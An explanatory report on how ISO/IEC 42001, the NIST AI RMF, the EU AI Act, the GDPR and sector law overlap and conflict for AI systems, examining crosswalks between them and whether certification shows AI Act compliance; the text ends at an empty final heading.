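# Overlapping AI standards: where they conflict and how organisations resolve the gaps

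## Which standards and laws can apply to the same AI system?

Organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) often follow several sets of rules at once. Some are laws, and others are standards and frameworks that expert committees write and organisations adopt by choice or because a customer insists. The rules overlap considerably, since most require an organisation to identify the risks of its AI systems, keep records and name the people responsible. But different bodies wrote them for different purposes, so evidence that satisfies one may do little to satisfy another.

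Five sets of rules can apply to an AI system that scores loan applicants for a bank operating in both the European Union and the United States. The bank adopts two of them by choice. Its business customers may want to see a certificate against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and its American risk staff may work from the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency. The other three are not optional. The EU's AI Act classes credit scoring as a high-risk use, banking supervisors examine how the bank lends and which models it relies on, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives applicants rights against the bank because the system processes their personal data.

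### Standards, certificates and conformity assessment

A standard is a document in which a recognised body sets out agreed requirements or guidance. Following it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Some standards allow certification, in which an outside company called a certification body audits an organisation and issues a certificate if the organisation meets the requirements. Other people and organisations may rely on the certificate as evidence, but it has no legal effect of its own.

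EU product law gives harmonised standards a stronger role. The European Commission, the EU's executive, requests these from the European standardisation organisations (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI), whose committees turn a law's requirements into technical specifications. If the Commission finds that a standard reflects the law accurately, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A product that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must treat the requirements the standard covers as met unless they can show otherwise. For the AI Act, the Commission has requested standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality and human oversight. It expected CEN and CENELEC to publish the first of these in 2026, after which it would still have to review them.

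Conformity assessment determines, before a product goes on sale, whether it meets the legal requirements. The manufacturer carries out the assessment alone for some products, but others must also involve a notified body, which is an outside assessor that a member state has designated.

| Layer | Who wrote it | Binding? | What it governs | What proof it requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC | No | The organisation | A certificate, for those who want one |
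| NIST AI RMF | US standards agency | No | The process of managing AI risk | None; no certificate exists |
| AI Act | European Parliament and Council | Yes | The AI system and the parties that supply or use it | Conformity assessment and technical documentation, for high-risk systems |
| Sector law | Legislators and sector regulators | Yes | The product, or the regulated firm | Conformity assessment of the product, or examination by a supervisor |
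| Rights law (GDPR) | European Parliament and Council | Yes | The use of personal data and the rights of the people concerned | Records of processing; an impact assessment where the risk is high |

### The voluntary layers: ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST AI RMF

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It covers management systems, which ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023) defines as the interacting elements of an organisation that establish policies and objectives, and the processes to achieve them. In practice, that means written policies, assigned roles, records and regular reviews. Organisations of any size that provide or use AI can apply the standard. An auditor who certifies the bank under it certifies how the bank runs its AI activities, not the accuracy or fairness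 of the scoring model.

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. The organisation works out its context and its role towards each AI system (clause 4), secures the commitment of its top management (5), plans for risks (6), provides people and resources (7), runs the planned processes (8), audits and reviews them (9) and corrects failures (10). ISO 9001, on quality, and ISO/IEC 27001, on information security, have the same structure, because ISO/IEC (2021), the rulebook for the committees that write such standards, prescribes identical clause numbers, titles and core definitions for every management system standard. A bank with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate therefore already has an internal audit programme, a management review and document control, and can extend them to AI instead of building new ones.

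ISO/IEC 42001 adds requirements mostly in clause 6 and Annex A. Clause 6 requires an AI risk assessment, a plan for treating the risks and an assessment of how an AI system affects individuals and societies. Annex A lists controls, which are specific measures for limiting risk. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) counts thirty-eight of them under nine objectives. An organisation need not adopt them all. It writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it considers necessary and justifies each inclusion or exclusion. It also sets the scope of its management system and its criteria for acceptable risk. Two certified banks may therefore have different controls, and one bank's certificate may cover only one department. Certificates typically run for three years, with a surveillance audit each year.

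CEN adopted the text unchanged as a European standard in March 2026, but that did not make it a harmonised standard for the AI Act. The European Commission considers the text's goals and definitions out of line with the quality management system that the Act requires, and has requested a separate standard for that system, EN 18286.

NIST published its *AI Risk Management Framework* for voluntary use on 26 January 2023, after developing it over eighteen months with more than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government. The framework has four functions. Govern covers policies, accountability and culture. Map covers the context in which a system will work and what could go wrong there. Measure covers testing and tracking those risks, and Manage covers ranking and acting on them. The framework describes outcomes for each function but leaves the method open, so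 organisations can adopt as much of it as they find useful. NIST has also published a profile for generative AI, which, according to Dhiman, identifies twelve risk areas and proposes more than two hundred actions. In April 2026, it released a concept note for a critical infrastructure profile.

NIST is revising its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). According to the framework's web edition, the White House instructed the agency in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. A company that built its internal policy on the 2023 text can keep using it, since neither version is binding.

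Voluntary documents can gain legal weight when a legislature refers to them. Dhiman notes that Colorado's original AI statute recognised the NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for a legal defence. The state repealed and replaced that statute in 2026.

### The AI Act and its amended dates

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It sets duties according to an AI system's intended purpose and divides them between the provider and the deployer. The provider places the system on the market or puts it into service under its own name, and the deployer uses it under its own authority. A bank that builds and uses its own scoring tool is both provider and deployer.

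The Act prohibits a short list of practices outright and applies most of its duties to high-risk systems. These duties cover risk management, data governance, technical documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may serve one of the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education or credit scoring. Or it may be a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside assessment. In 2026 the EU narrowed this second route to exclude AI functions that only add convenience or improve performance, unless their failure would endanger health or safety. Some other systems are subject only to transparency duties, such as marking synthetic images as artificial. The Act places few requirements on most remaining AI systems, though it has separate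 rules for providers of general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots.

These rules take effect in stages. The original prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Most of the remaining provisions, including transparency duties, followed on 2 August 2026. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has also banned AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

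The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* sets out the original dates for the Act's high-risk rules, which were August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and in force since 27 July 2026, postponed those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The legislators said that neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready.

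The Commission had wanted to tie the start of the duties to the availability of standards. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), Parliament and Council refused and fixed the dates instead. The duties will therefore begin on those dates even if the harmonised standards are late again.

If a system is lawfully on the market before its compliance date, the high-risk rules apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. The same applies to later units of the same type and model, as long as one unit was sold in time. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The GDPR already applies to the bank's scoring tool, but the Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet, and may not for some years after 2027 if the tool stays as it is.

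### Sector law and rights law

Sector law regulates an activity or a product whether or not AI is involved. In the EU, a medical device manufacturer must put its product through the conformity assessment required by device law. If the device contains high-risk AI, that assessment will also cover the AI Act's requirements. The rules for machinery differ because the 2026 amendments moved most of the AI requirements into machinery law itself. In banking, supervisors often check compliance through examinations. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the US, has given its examiners a framework for evaluating banks' use of AI, or "Super Intelligence", the US administration's current term for it. OCC (2026) covers credit decisions and fraud detection, with components on model risk, data governance, outside vendors and testing. The framework is written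 for examiners, but a bank that knows what they will look for has good reason to prepare the same material.

Rights law focuses on the people an AI system affects. The GDPR requires a legal basis for every use of personal data and gives people rights, such as the right to access their data and have errors corrected. An organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before any processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. The AI Act leaves these rules in place, apart from two narrow provisions on using personal data to correct bias and in supervised test environments.

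### Why the layers accumulated

No single body could have written all of these rules. ISO and IEC cannot make law, and their standards have to suit firms in any country, which is one reason why ISO/IEC 42001 lets each organisation decide what risk is acceptable. NIST advises and measures but does not regulate. The EU can legislate, but it based the AI Act mainly on its power over the internal market, so the Act took the form of product law, with conditions that a system must meet before it is sold. The GDPR came eight years earlier and rests on the right to the protection of personal data. Much sector law began even earlier, with machines and medicines that contained no AI, so legislators had no reason to address biased training data or unpredictable models. The EU applies the AI Act alongside product law because, it says, the Act addresses risks specific to AI that the older requirements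 do not cover.

The instruments also define risk differently because they have different purposes. ISO/IEC defines it as the "effect of uncertainty", which can be good or bad. The NIST AI RMF treats it as something to measure repeatedly and in context. Under the AI Act it means possible harm, and whether a system counts as high-risk depends largely on whether its purpose appears on a list. The bank could rate its scoring tool as low-risk by its own criteria, build its management system around that rating, and still have a high-risk system under EU law. Dhiman argues that, because of such differences, tables matching the instruments control by control can mislead by suggesting that one instrument can replace another. He has not tested this conceptual argument in organisations, but the scoring tool shows how the problem can arise.

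### Overlap, gap and conflict

When two of these instruments apply to the same system, any pair of their requirements can relate in one of three ways, and each requires different work.

Two standards or laws overlap where they require the same thing, so one piece of work can be used for both. Article 27 of the AI Act will require certain deployers to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights, and part of that assessment repeats the GDPR's data protection impact assessment (DPIA). Under Article 27(4), as amended in 2026, the deployer may refer to the relevant sections of its DPIA or copy them into the fundamental rights assessment.

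A gap exists where one instrument requires something that another omits. Clause 4.1 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to determine whether climate change is a relevant issue for it, but the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not. A more consequential gap concerns registration. If a system's use is on the Act's list of high-risk uses but the provider considers the system exempt from the high-risk rules, the provider must still register it in an EU database. ISO/IEC 42001 has no such requirement, so a certified provider could pass every audit without registering the system.

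Two instruments conflict when no single action can satisfy both. Article 10 of the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to look for bias in their data and correct it. To find out whether a scoring tool disadvantages an ethnic minority, a provider may need to know which applicants belong to it, but Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data on ethnic origin unless an exception applies. Without the applicants' explicit consent, the provider could be unable to comply with both. The EU resolved this with Article 4a of the AI Act, which permits the processing where it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. The provider must keep the sensitive data from other parties and delete them once it has corrected the bias. A standards body could not have created this exception, because a voluntary standard cannot authorise what the GDPR forbids.

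## How is a crosswalk between two standards made, and how far can it be trusted?

Organisations that follow several instruments use crosswalks to find the overlaps between them. A crosswalk is a table that lists each requirement of one instrument beside the requirements of another that cover the same subject. A bank that has worked through the NIST AI RMF can look up which parts of ISO/IEC 42001 it has probably met already. Whether it can rely on the answer depends on how the table's makers decided that two requirements match, which many tables do not explain.

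### The crosswalks on NIST's website

NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* page lists about a dozen crosswalks between the AI RMF and other documents. Microsoft supplied the one for ISO/IEC 42001, and INCITS, a US committee for information technology standards, supplied three for other ISO/IEC standards on AI. Singapore's media regulator matched its own testing framework with NIST's generative AI profile. Japan's AI Safety Institute compared terms and concepts with the Japanese guidelines for business, and a Korean standards association did the same for its guidebook on trustworthy AI. NIST made a few itself. The only crosswalk on the page that concerns the AI Act dates from January 2023, when the Act was still a proposal.

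NIST lists a crosswalk only if it reflects the AI RMF accurately, contains no advertising and refers to a resource that anyone can use online without charge. NIST staff check submissions against these conditions. The accuracy condition covers only the NIST side of the table, so a crosswalk could misquote the other document and still qualify. NIST seems to have applied the free-access condition leniently, since ISO standards cost money. Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024), an identical edition of ISO/IEC 42001, sells for about 242 Australian dollars. NIST states that listing a crosswalk does not mean that it endorses the other resource or that either document fully covers the other.

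The crosswalks vary in how detailed they are. INCITS matched ISO/IEC 23894, a guide to AI risk management, to the four functions of the AI RMF, so its table has four rows. Its crosswalk for two standards on AI life cycles and applications is an essay. Microsoft's table for ISO/IEC 42001 is much more detailed, with a row for each of the AI RMF's 72 subcategories, which are one-sentence outcomes grouped under the functions.

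### Three rows of the ISO/IEC 42001 table

Microsoft made its crosswalk from the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. Many of the crosswalk's references are to Annex B, which gives guidance on the controls in Annex A under matching numbers. The table NIST publishes lists numbers and titles but gives no reasons for the matches, so readers have to judge each one themselves.

Govern 2.2 calls for an organisation's staff and partners to be trained in AI risk management. Microsoft matched it with clause 7.2, on competence. The match is close, because a bank that trains its staff to meet clause 7.2 will have done much of what Govern 2.2 describes. But clause 7.2 also lets an organisation rely on people's education or experience, so a bank could meet it without any training by hiring people who are already qualified.

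Measure 2.11 calls for an evaluation of fairness and bias, with documented results. Microsoft matched it to the guidance on assessing a system's impact on individuals, groups and society. The two subjects are related, but an impact assessment can leave much of the fairness evaluation undone. An assessment of the bank's scoring tool, for example, could describe what a wrongful refusal does to an applicant without anyone comparing refusal rates between ethnic groups.

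The match for Manage 2.4 is looser still. Manage 2.4 concerns mechanisms for switching off or replacing a system whose behaviour no longer fits its intended use. The ISO entries listed beside it cover intended use, information for users, technical documentation and processes for responsible design. A company might describe a shutdown procedure under any of them, but none of the four titles refers to one. Microsoft matched decommissioning, in Govern 1.7, with the guidance on operation and monitoring, but did not list that guidance for Manage 2.4.

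The table also contains clerical errors. The row for Govern 3.2 lists B.3.2 under the title of clause 9.3.2, "Management review inputs", and the row for Map 1.4 lists B.2.2, the AI policy, as "Customers". These errors are easy to spot with the standard at hand, but anyone using the free table to avoid buying it will miss them.

### Coverage depends on the direction

Coverage is the share of one instrument's requirements that have at least one match in the other, so it can differ by direction. In Microsoft's table, all 72 NIST subcategories have an ISO match (100 per cent). In the opposite direction, the table cites 27 of the 32 numbered requirements in clauses 4 to 10 of ISO/IEC 42001 (84 per cent). It omits 4.2 (the needs of interested parties), 6.3 (planning of changes), 7.5.1 and 7.5.2 (documented information) and 8.1 (operational planning and control).

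The difference arises because Microsoft started from the NIST list and looked for an ISO match for each entry. ISO clauses that it did not match to any NIST entry are therefore missing from the crosswalk, while other parts of the standard appear repeatedly. The guidance on assessing impacts on individuals and groups, for example, appears in sixteen of the 72 rows.

A bank that had achieved every outcome in the AI RMF might mistake 100 per cent for readiness for certification. Its auditor would still expect evidence for the five clauses that the table omits, which an organisation cannot exclude as it can an Annex A control. The AI RMF may still cover some of the omitted subjects. Manage 4.1, for example, mentions change management, which is close to clause 6.3, and a search that began with the ISO clauses would probably have found it. INCITS did look in both directions at least once. In its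 crosswalk for ISO/IEC 23894, also on the NIST site, it notes that the clause on communication and consultation has no counterpart in the AI RMF.

### Recording what kind of match it is

NIST has a more exact method, which it developed for cybersecurity and privacy documents. *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024) recommends that mappers write down who will use the mapping and why, then choose which relations to record, before comparing pairs of requirements. It describes a plain crosswalk, which records only that two requirements are related, as the least informative style. Microsoft's table is a plain crosswalk, so Govern 2.2 and Manage 2.4 look equally well matched in it.

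Their set-theory style has five relations. A separate style, which shows how one requirement helps to achieve another, adds the relation "contrary". The last column of the table below shows what each relation would mean for an organisation that already meets requirement B and now has to meet requirement A.

| Relation | Meaning | Work left on A |
|---|---|---|
| A equals B | Same content, though the wording may differ | None |
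| A is a subset of B | B contains everything in A and more | None |
| A is a superset of B | A contains everything in B and more | The additional part of A |
| A intersects with B | They share some content, and each has some of its own | Some, but the relation does not show how much |
| No relationship | No shared content | All of A |
| A is contrary to B | Part of A contradicts part of B | Possibly impossible without changing how it meets B |

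Mappers must also choose whether to compare wording, meaning or practical results, and the choice can change the answer. Scarfone and colleagues give the example of two nearly identical NIST requirements on managing identities, one of which refers to "users" and the other to "individuals". The requirements intersect when compared by wording, but are equal when compared by meaning, provided the two words refer to the same people in both documents.

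The set-theory style has no "contrary" relationship, so readers looking for conflicts can miss them. Suppose a mapper used that style to compare the AI Act's duty to look for bias with the GDPR's prohibition on processing data about ethnic origin. Both concern sensitive data, so the mapper would have to choose "intersects with", and a reader would see a partial overlap instead of a conflict.

The Secure Controls Framework's *NIST IR 8477-Based Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) uses the five relations to map ISO/IEC 42001 to the framework's own catalogue of security and privacy controls. For clauses 4 to 6.1.2, most of the relations are "intersects with", some are "subset of" and none are "equal". Clause 4.1 is linked to eleven controls, ten of which only intersect with it. This mapping is more cautious than a plain crosswalk, and probably more accurate.

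Even so, the relations depend on judgement. The mapping treats clauses 4.1, 4.2, 4.4 and 5.1 as subsets of one very broad control on having policies and processes for AI risk. A company with such policies would appear to meet all four clauses, though an auditor would expect separate evidence for the organisation's context, its interested parties and the commitment of its managers. The mapping also contains opinions, such as a note beside clause 4.1 that dismisses the reference to climate change as an attempt to "push a political agenda". Scarfone and colleagues recommend that other experts review a sample of each mapping, because one person's bias can otherwise shape the whole table.

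### From 154 obligations to 12 controls

*UGAF-ITS* (Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal, 2026) goes further and merges ISO/IEC 42001, the AI Act and the NIST AI RMF into one set of controls for intelligent transport systems, such as junctions where AI detects pedestrians and adjusts the signals. The paper describes its method in enough detail for others to check it.

They began by breaking each instrument into single obligations. ISO/IEC 42001 yielded 55, from the 38 controls in Annex A and 17 requirements in the main clauses. The AI Act yielded 37, after they set aside eight that concern conformity assessment bodies, market surveillance and CE marking, the mark that shows a product meets EU law. They took 62 of NIST's 72 subcategories, for a total of 154 obligations. They then labelled each obligation with its subject, the kind of duty, the kind of evidence, and the stage of the system's life when it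 applies.

Next, they compared pairs of obligations using three tests:

- **Intent.** Do both obligations require the same action on the same thing, such as a dataset or a risk register? If not, they stay separate.
- **Evidence.** Would one document satisfy an assessor who asked about either obligation? If not, the two can still share a control, but the organisation keeps separate documents.
- **Strictness.** Does everyone who meets one obligation also meet the other?

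Obligation a is stricter than obligation b if every way of meeting a also meets b. The stricter obligation then defines the shared control, and the weaker one remains as a reference. If neither is stricter, the control requires both obligations, so the organisation needs a solution that meets them together.

Where requirements overlap, Butt and colleagues choose the strictest implementable one. "Implementable" means that someone within the deployment can do it, which rules out tasks for outside bodies. On risk management, for instance, ISO/IEC 42001 uses a cycle of reviews, while Article 9 of the AI Act requires a continuous process over the system's whole life, so Article 9 defines the control. The rule suits a junction that is high-risk anyway, but a company that applied it to all its AI would hold even a spam filter to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

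The method has no outcome for a real conflict between two obligations, where S(a) and S(b) have nothing in common and no control can require both. The paper's decision table covers differences in strictness and evidence, and tasks for outside bodies, but not this case. The three instruments also do not include the GDPR, the source of the conflict over data on ethnic origin.

### Following one control to the end

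Butt and colleagues illustrate the whole procedure with data quality. They start with four obligations from ISO/IEC 42001, five from Article 10 of the AI Act and three from the Map function of the AI RMF. All twelve concern datasets, but the intent test separates those that require data to be relevant, representative and complete from those that require a search for unfair bias. The result is two controls, Data Quality Assurance and Bias Detection.

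On data quality, the researchers judge the AI Act stricter than ISO/IEC 42001. Article 10 of the Act sets out in detail what good data governance involves, whereas Annex A of the ISO standard requires data management without prescribing its content, so they conclude that anyone who meets Article 10 also meets the ISO controls. Article 10(5) also permitted the use of sensitive personal data to detect bias. Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor the AI RMF has a similar provision, so the researchers kept it as an addition specific to the Act. The EU has since put this permission in Article 4a, so the catalogue needs updating.

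A single Data Quality Report serves as evidence for both controls and all three instruments. In the example of an urban junction, the company that installed the roadside equipment produces the report and the transport authority is responsible for it, so the two need a contract that obliges the installer to hand it over. This advice is useful, but the researchers hold the authority responsible as the deployer, while Article 10 binds the provider. Article 10 would apply to the authority only if it were also the provider, for example because it had substantially modified the system.

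### The figures for coverage and paperwork

The researchers put their catalogue into a software tool and ran it on four invented deployments. No transport operator supplied data or reviewed the scenarios. For the two deployments with AI in vehicles, at the roadside and in the cloud, the tool calculated average coverage of 91.7 per cent and a 45.9 per cent reduction in documents, from 37 to 20.

The coverage figure is the average of 94.5 per cent for ISO/IEC 42001, 91.9 for the AI Act and 88.7 for the AI RMF. Those percentages correspond to 52 of 55, 34 of 37 and 55 of 62 obligations, or 141 of 154 in total. Elsewhere the paper states that all 154 obligations lead to at least one control. Coverage would then be 100 per cent, because all twelve controls are active in these two deployments, so either that statement or the coverage figure must be wrong.

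The figure also leaves out the items the researchers excluded at the start. When these are counted, coverage falls to about 76 per cent for both the Act's roughly 45 high-risk obligations and the 72 NIST subcategories. A provider still has to register its system and affix the CE marking, whether or not a crosswalk counts these tasks. Butt and colleagues state that coverage does not measure readiness for compliance.

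The saving in documents depends on the starting point of 37, which is the researchers' own estimate of what a company would write if it handled each instrument separately. They also tested starting points of 33 and 41 documents, which gave savings of 39.4 and 51.2 per cent. Ten of the 37 documents are for the AI RMF, which doesn't require any. Without those ten, all 20 combined documents would still be needed, because each serves at least two of the three instruments, so the saving would be 7 documents out of 27, or about 26 per cent. The tool counts documents, not hours of work, so a long combined report counts the same as a short one.

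The number of controls also depends partly on judgment. When the researchers merged the obligations into eight controls instead of twelve, none of their structural measures got worse. They kept twelve because activities such as designing human oversight and intervening in a running system happen at different times and often involve different people.

### Checking the references against the standard

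The UGAF-ITS catalogue cites numbers in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 as high as A.18, but the annex's controls stop at A.10. Annex B contains the guidance on those controls (ISO, 2023), and the headings that Standards Australia publishes for it run from B.2 to B.10, including 38 for individual controls. The consultancy RiskProfs also describes Annex A as having 38 controls, from A.2 to A.10.

Six of the twelve UGAF-ITS controls cite ISO control numbers that do not exist. Three of the six (human override, transparency and supplier assessment) have no other ISO references, so as published they draw on two instruments, although the paper reports three for every control. The transparency and supplier references are easy to correct because the standard covers information for users in A.8.2 and suppliers in A.10.3. Human override is harder because no heading in the annex mentions it.

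Some of the numbers that do exist point to the wrong subject. The catalogue assigns A.9 to accuracy and A.10 to robustness and security, but these sections cover, respectively, the use of AI systems and relations with suppliers and customers. It assigns A.7.4, the standard's control on data quality, to bias, so a company that followed the references for Data Quality Assurance would miss that control. The catalogue also cites three subcategories of NIST's Govern 1, which the researchers say they left out.

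The tool nevertheless reported 100 per cent traceability. It checks that every link leads from an obligation to a control and on to a document within its own catalogue, so a wrong number passes if the researchers entered it consistently. They acknowledge that the check confirms only how they encoded the catalogue, and does not show that experts would agree with the mappings.

The UGAF-ITS catalogue and Microsoft's table show how much two mappings of the same documents can differ. The comparison is rough because UGAF-ITS links each instrument to a shared control rather than directly to the other instruments. The Annex B numbers in Microsoft's table correspond to the Annex A numbers in UGAF-ITS.

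| NIST subcategory | ISO references, Microsoft | ISO references, Butt and colleagues | In common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map 2.3, data and scientific integrity | B.6.1.3, B.6.2.4, B.6.2.7, B.7.2 to B.7.6 | A.7.1 to A.7.3 | 7.2 and 7.3 |
| Map 3.5, human oversight | B.6.1.3, B.6.2.7, B.8.2 | Clause 5, A.15.1, A.15.2 | None |
| Map 5.1, likelihood and size of impacts | 6.1.2, B.5.2 | Clause 6.1, A.4.1 to A.4.3 | 6.1.2 |
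| Measure 2.5, validity and reliability | B.6.2.4, B.6.2.5, B.6.2.7, B.8.2 | A.9 | None |
| Measure 2.11, fairness and bias | B.5.4, B.5.5 | A.7.4 | None |
| Govern 6.1, third parties | B.10.2, B.10.3 | A.18 | None |

Some of this disagreement comes from wrong numbers, and correcting them would bring the two closer on suppliers. The difference on fairness may be one of judgement, because Microsoft treated bias as a question of impact on people, while Butt and colleagues treated it as a question of data.

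Even with correct references, the instruments would still differ in legal status and purpose. Dhiman's scheme keeps the risk results from each instrument separate.

### Do mappers agree with one another?

Researchers usually test a method like this by having two people apply it independently and comparing the results. They often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance: κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where p₀ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Butt and colleagues have not yet measured kappa, but they plan to have two practitioners label 30 of the obligations and are aiming for at least 0.70. Microsoft's table includes no such test, and no study appears to have measured agreement between people who independently mapped ISO/IEC 42001, the AI Act and the AI RMF.

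The nearest evidence comes from software security. *AppSec Core* (2026) describes a model that sorts security requirements from many sources under common objectives. Its developers tested it against links NIST had published between its secure software framework and other guides. The model gave 42.8 per cent of the linked pairs the same main objective, compared with 8.7 per cent of randomly shuffled pairs. When secondary objectives were also counted, the figures were 70.3 and 21.2 per cent. The two mappings therefore have a good deal in common, but more than half of the linked pairs had different main objectives. Links that the developers generated from similarity agreed with an outside reference much less than those they had curated. The developers have not measured agreement between raters, and no independent expert has reviewed the model.

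*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) measured how well people agreed on a related task, scoring security controls from 0 to 3 with a written rubric. They gave the same score 60 per cent of the time and were within one point 96.7 per cent of the time. Kappa was 0.58 or 0.73, depending on how heavily the calculation penalises larger differences. They disagreed most often where a document described a measure but nothing showed that anyone enforced it. Matching requirements between two standards may well be harder than scoring controls, because the mapper has to interpret two texts written for different purposes.

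On this evidence, a crosswalk is a reasonable way to find the clauses a company should read, but weak support for any claim that the company has met them. The risk is greatest when one person made the table, since nobody can tell which of the matches another expert would have made.

Automation can remove some errors but not the need for judgement. *AspisAI* (2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes matches between standards and a fixed program accepts or rejects them. The program accepts a match only if both requirement numbers exist in its catalogue, the type of relation is permitted and the match agrees with references NIST has already published. The last condition makes the system cautious, but the program would also repeat any mistake in NIST's references and reject a correct match that NIST had missed. The condition on numbers is more clearly useful, because it would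 have rejected A.18, provided the catalogue came from the standard itself.

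## Does an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate show compliance with the EU AI Act?

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not show compliance with the EU AI Act. It shows that an auditor judged an organisation's management system to meet the standard, within the scope the organisation set. A certified organisation could still break the Act, because the standard and the Act differ in legal status, in what they govern and in whose risks they address.

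A software company that sells a credit-scoring tool to banks is a simple example because it is only a provider under the Act. If a bank builds its own tool, Article 17(4) lets it meet most of the Act's duty to run a quality management system by following EU financial rules on internal governance. The exceptions are the parts on risk management, monitoring after release and incident reporting.

### What gives a standard legal effect

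The software company will have a presumption of conformity only if it follows a standard that the Commission has cited in the Official Journal and that covers the requirement in question. Smith warns in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance*, a guide for practitioners, that a standard does not bring the presumption merely by being harmonised. The European Commission's *OJEU citation EC checklist* limits the presumption to the legal requirements that the standard, or the cited part of it, addresses.

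The Commission has not cited ISO/IEC 42001, even though CEN adopted it as a European standard. Smith reports in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the Act, signalled in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 did not completely match the Act's final text. The standard had come out five months earlier. Danish Standards, which runs the secretariat of the committee drafting the European standards, also said at a webinar that ISO/IEC 42001 would not give a presumption of conformity.

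The difference would matter in a dispute. Suppose an authority doubts that the company has examined its training data for bias, as Article 10 will require. If the company had followed a cited standard on data, the authority would have to show that the data did not meet the requirement. With only an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the company would have to show from its own records that the data did. It could include the certificate as evidence, but the authority would not have to rebut it.

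### The company or the product

*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes existing international standards as centred on organisations and calls for European standards that also address AI systems and products. These would cover a system from conception, when developers can already identify some risks, to monitoring and updates after release.

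If the software company also sells a tool for screening job applicants, one certificate can cover both products. An auditor would check that the company has a process for testing its systems and follows it. The Act will require risk management, technical documentation, logging and a conformity assessment for each tool separately. If the recruitment tool were much less accurate for older applicants than the company's documentation states, the company would be in breach of Article 15, but its certificate could remain valid. A competitor without ISO/IEC 42001 certification could still have a fully compliant tool.

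One part of the Act, Article 17, regulates the company as well as the product. It will require providers of high-risk systems to run a quality management system with written policies and procedures on thirteen subjects, including design control, testing, data management and managers' responsibilities. ISO/IEC 42001 resembles this article more than any other part of the Act, which is why companies ask whether a certificate is enough.

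### Whose risk counts

The Joint Research Centre was also early to observe that international standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisations using AI, whereas standards for the Act must put the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals first. It called the differences between the two approaches to risk "fundamental". It noted that a risk management standard designed to protect individuals would be new to AI and could draw on product safety standards, although those do not usually deal with fundamental rights. For data, it expected measures chosen to reduce the risks to people, beyond those that serve an organisation's general objectives.

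Suppose the scoring tool wrongly refuses 200 creditworthy applicants a year, and a bank would have earned €300 on each loan. Measured against the bank's objectives, the loss is €60,000 a year, and the bank and its supplier might reasonably decide that a better model would cost more than it saved. An applicant, though, could lose a home or a business. If most of the applicants refused belong to one ethnic group, the refusals may also amount to discrimination, and the bank's small loss would not be a defence.

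The contrast is less sharp for ISO/IEC 42001 than for the international standards as a whole. Clause 6 requires an impact assessment, so a certified company cannot ignore the 200 applicants, but it sets its own criteria for how much risk to accept. The Act also leaves room for judgement, because under Article 9 the provider decides whether the risk remaining after its precautions is acceptable. But the provider has to judge that risk by its effects on health, safety and fundamental rights, and an authority can reject its conclusion, whereas an ISO auditor mainly checks that the company applied its own criteria.

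### EN 18286, the standard written for Article 17

CEN and CENELEC formed a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. The committee missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The Joint Research Centre had already reported delays in 2024, when members struggled to agree on which new projects to start and what each should cover.

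EN 18286:2026, *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, is the standard for Article 17. In October 2025 the committee sent a full draft to the national standards bodies of 34 countries for comment (the enquiry stage). iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry, records that the formal vote closed on 11 June 2026. CEN and CENELEC adopted the text on 12 July. Later that month CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it as the first published standard in support of the Act.

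Publication alone did not give the standard a presumption of conformity, because the Commission also had to cite it in the Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks regulation, dates that citation to 14 October 2026, when Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 appeared there. BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026), a press release from the UK's national standards body, had already described the standard as "providing presumption of conformity" on 23 July. The early claim is unlikely to have harmed any company, since Article 17 does not apply to anyone until December 2027.

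### What EN 18286 adds to ISO/IEC 42001

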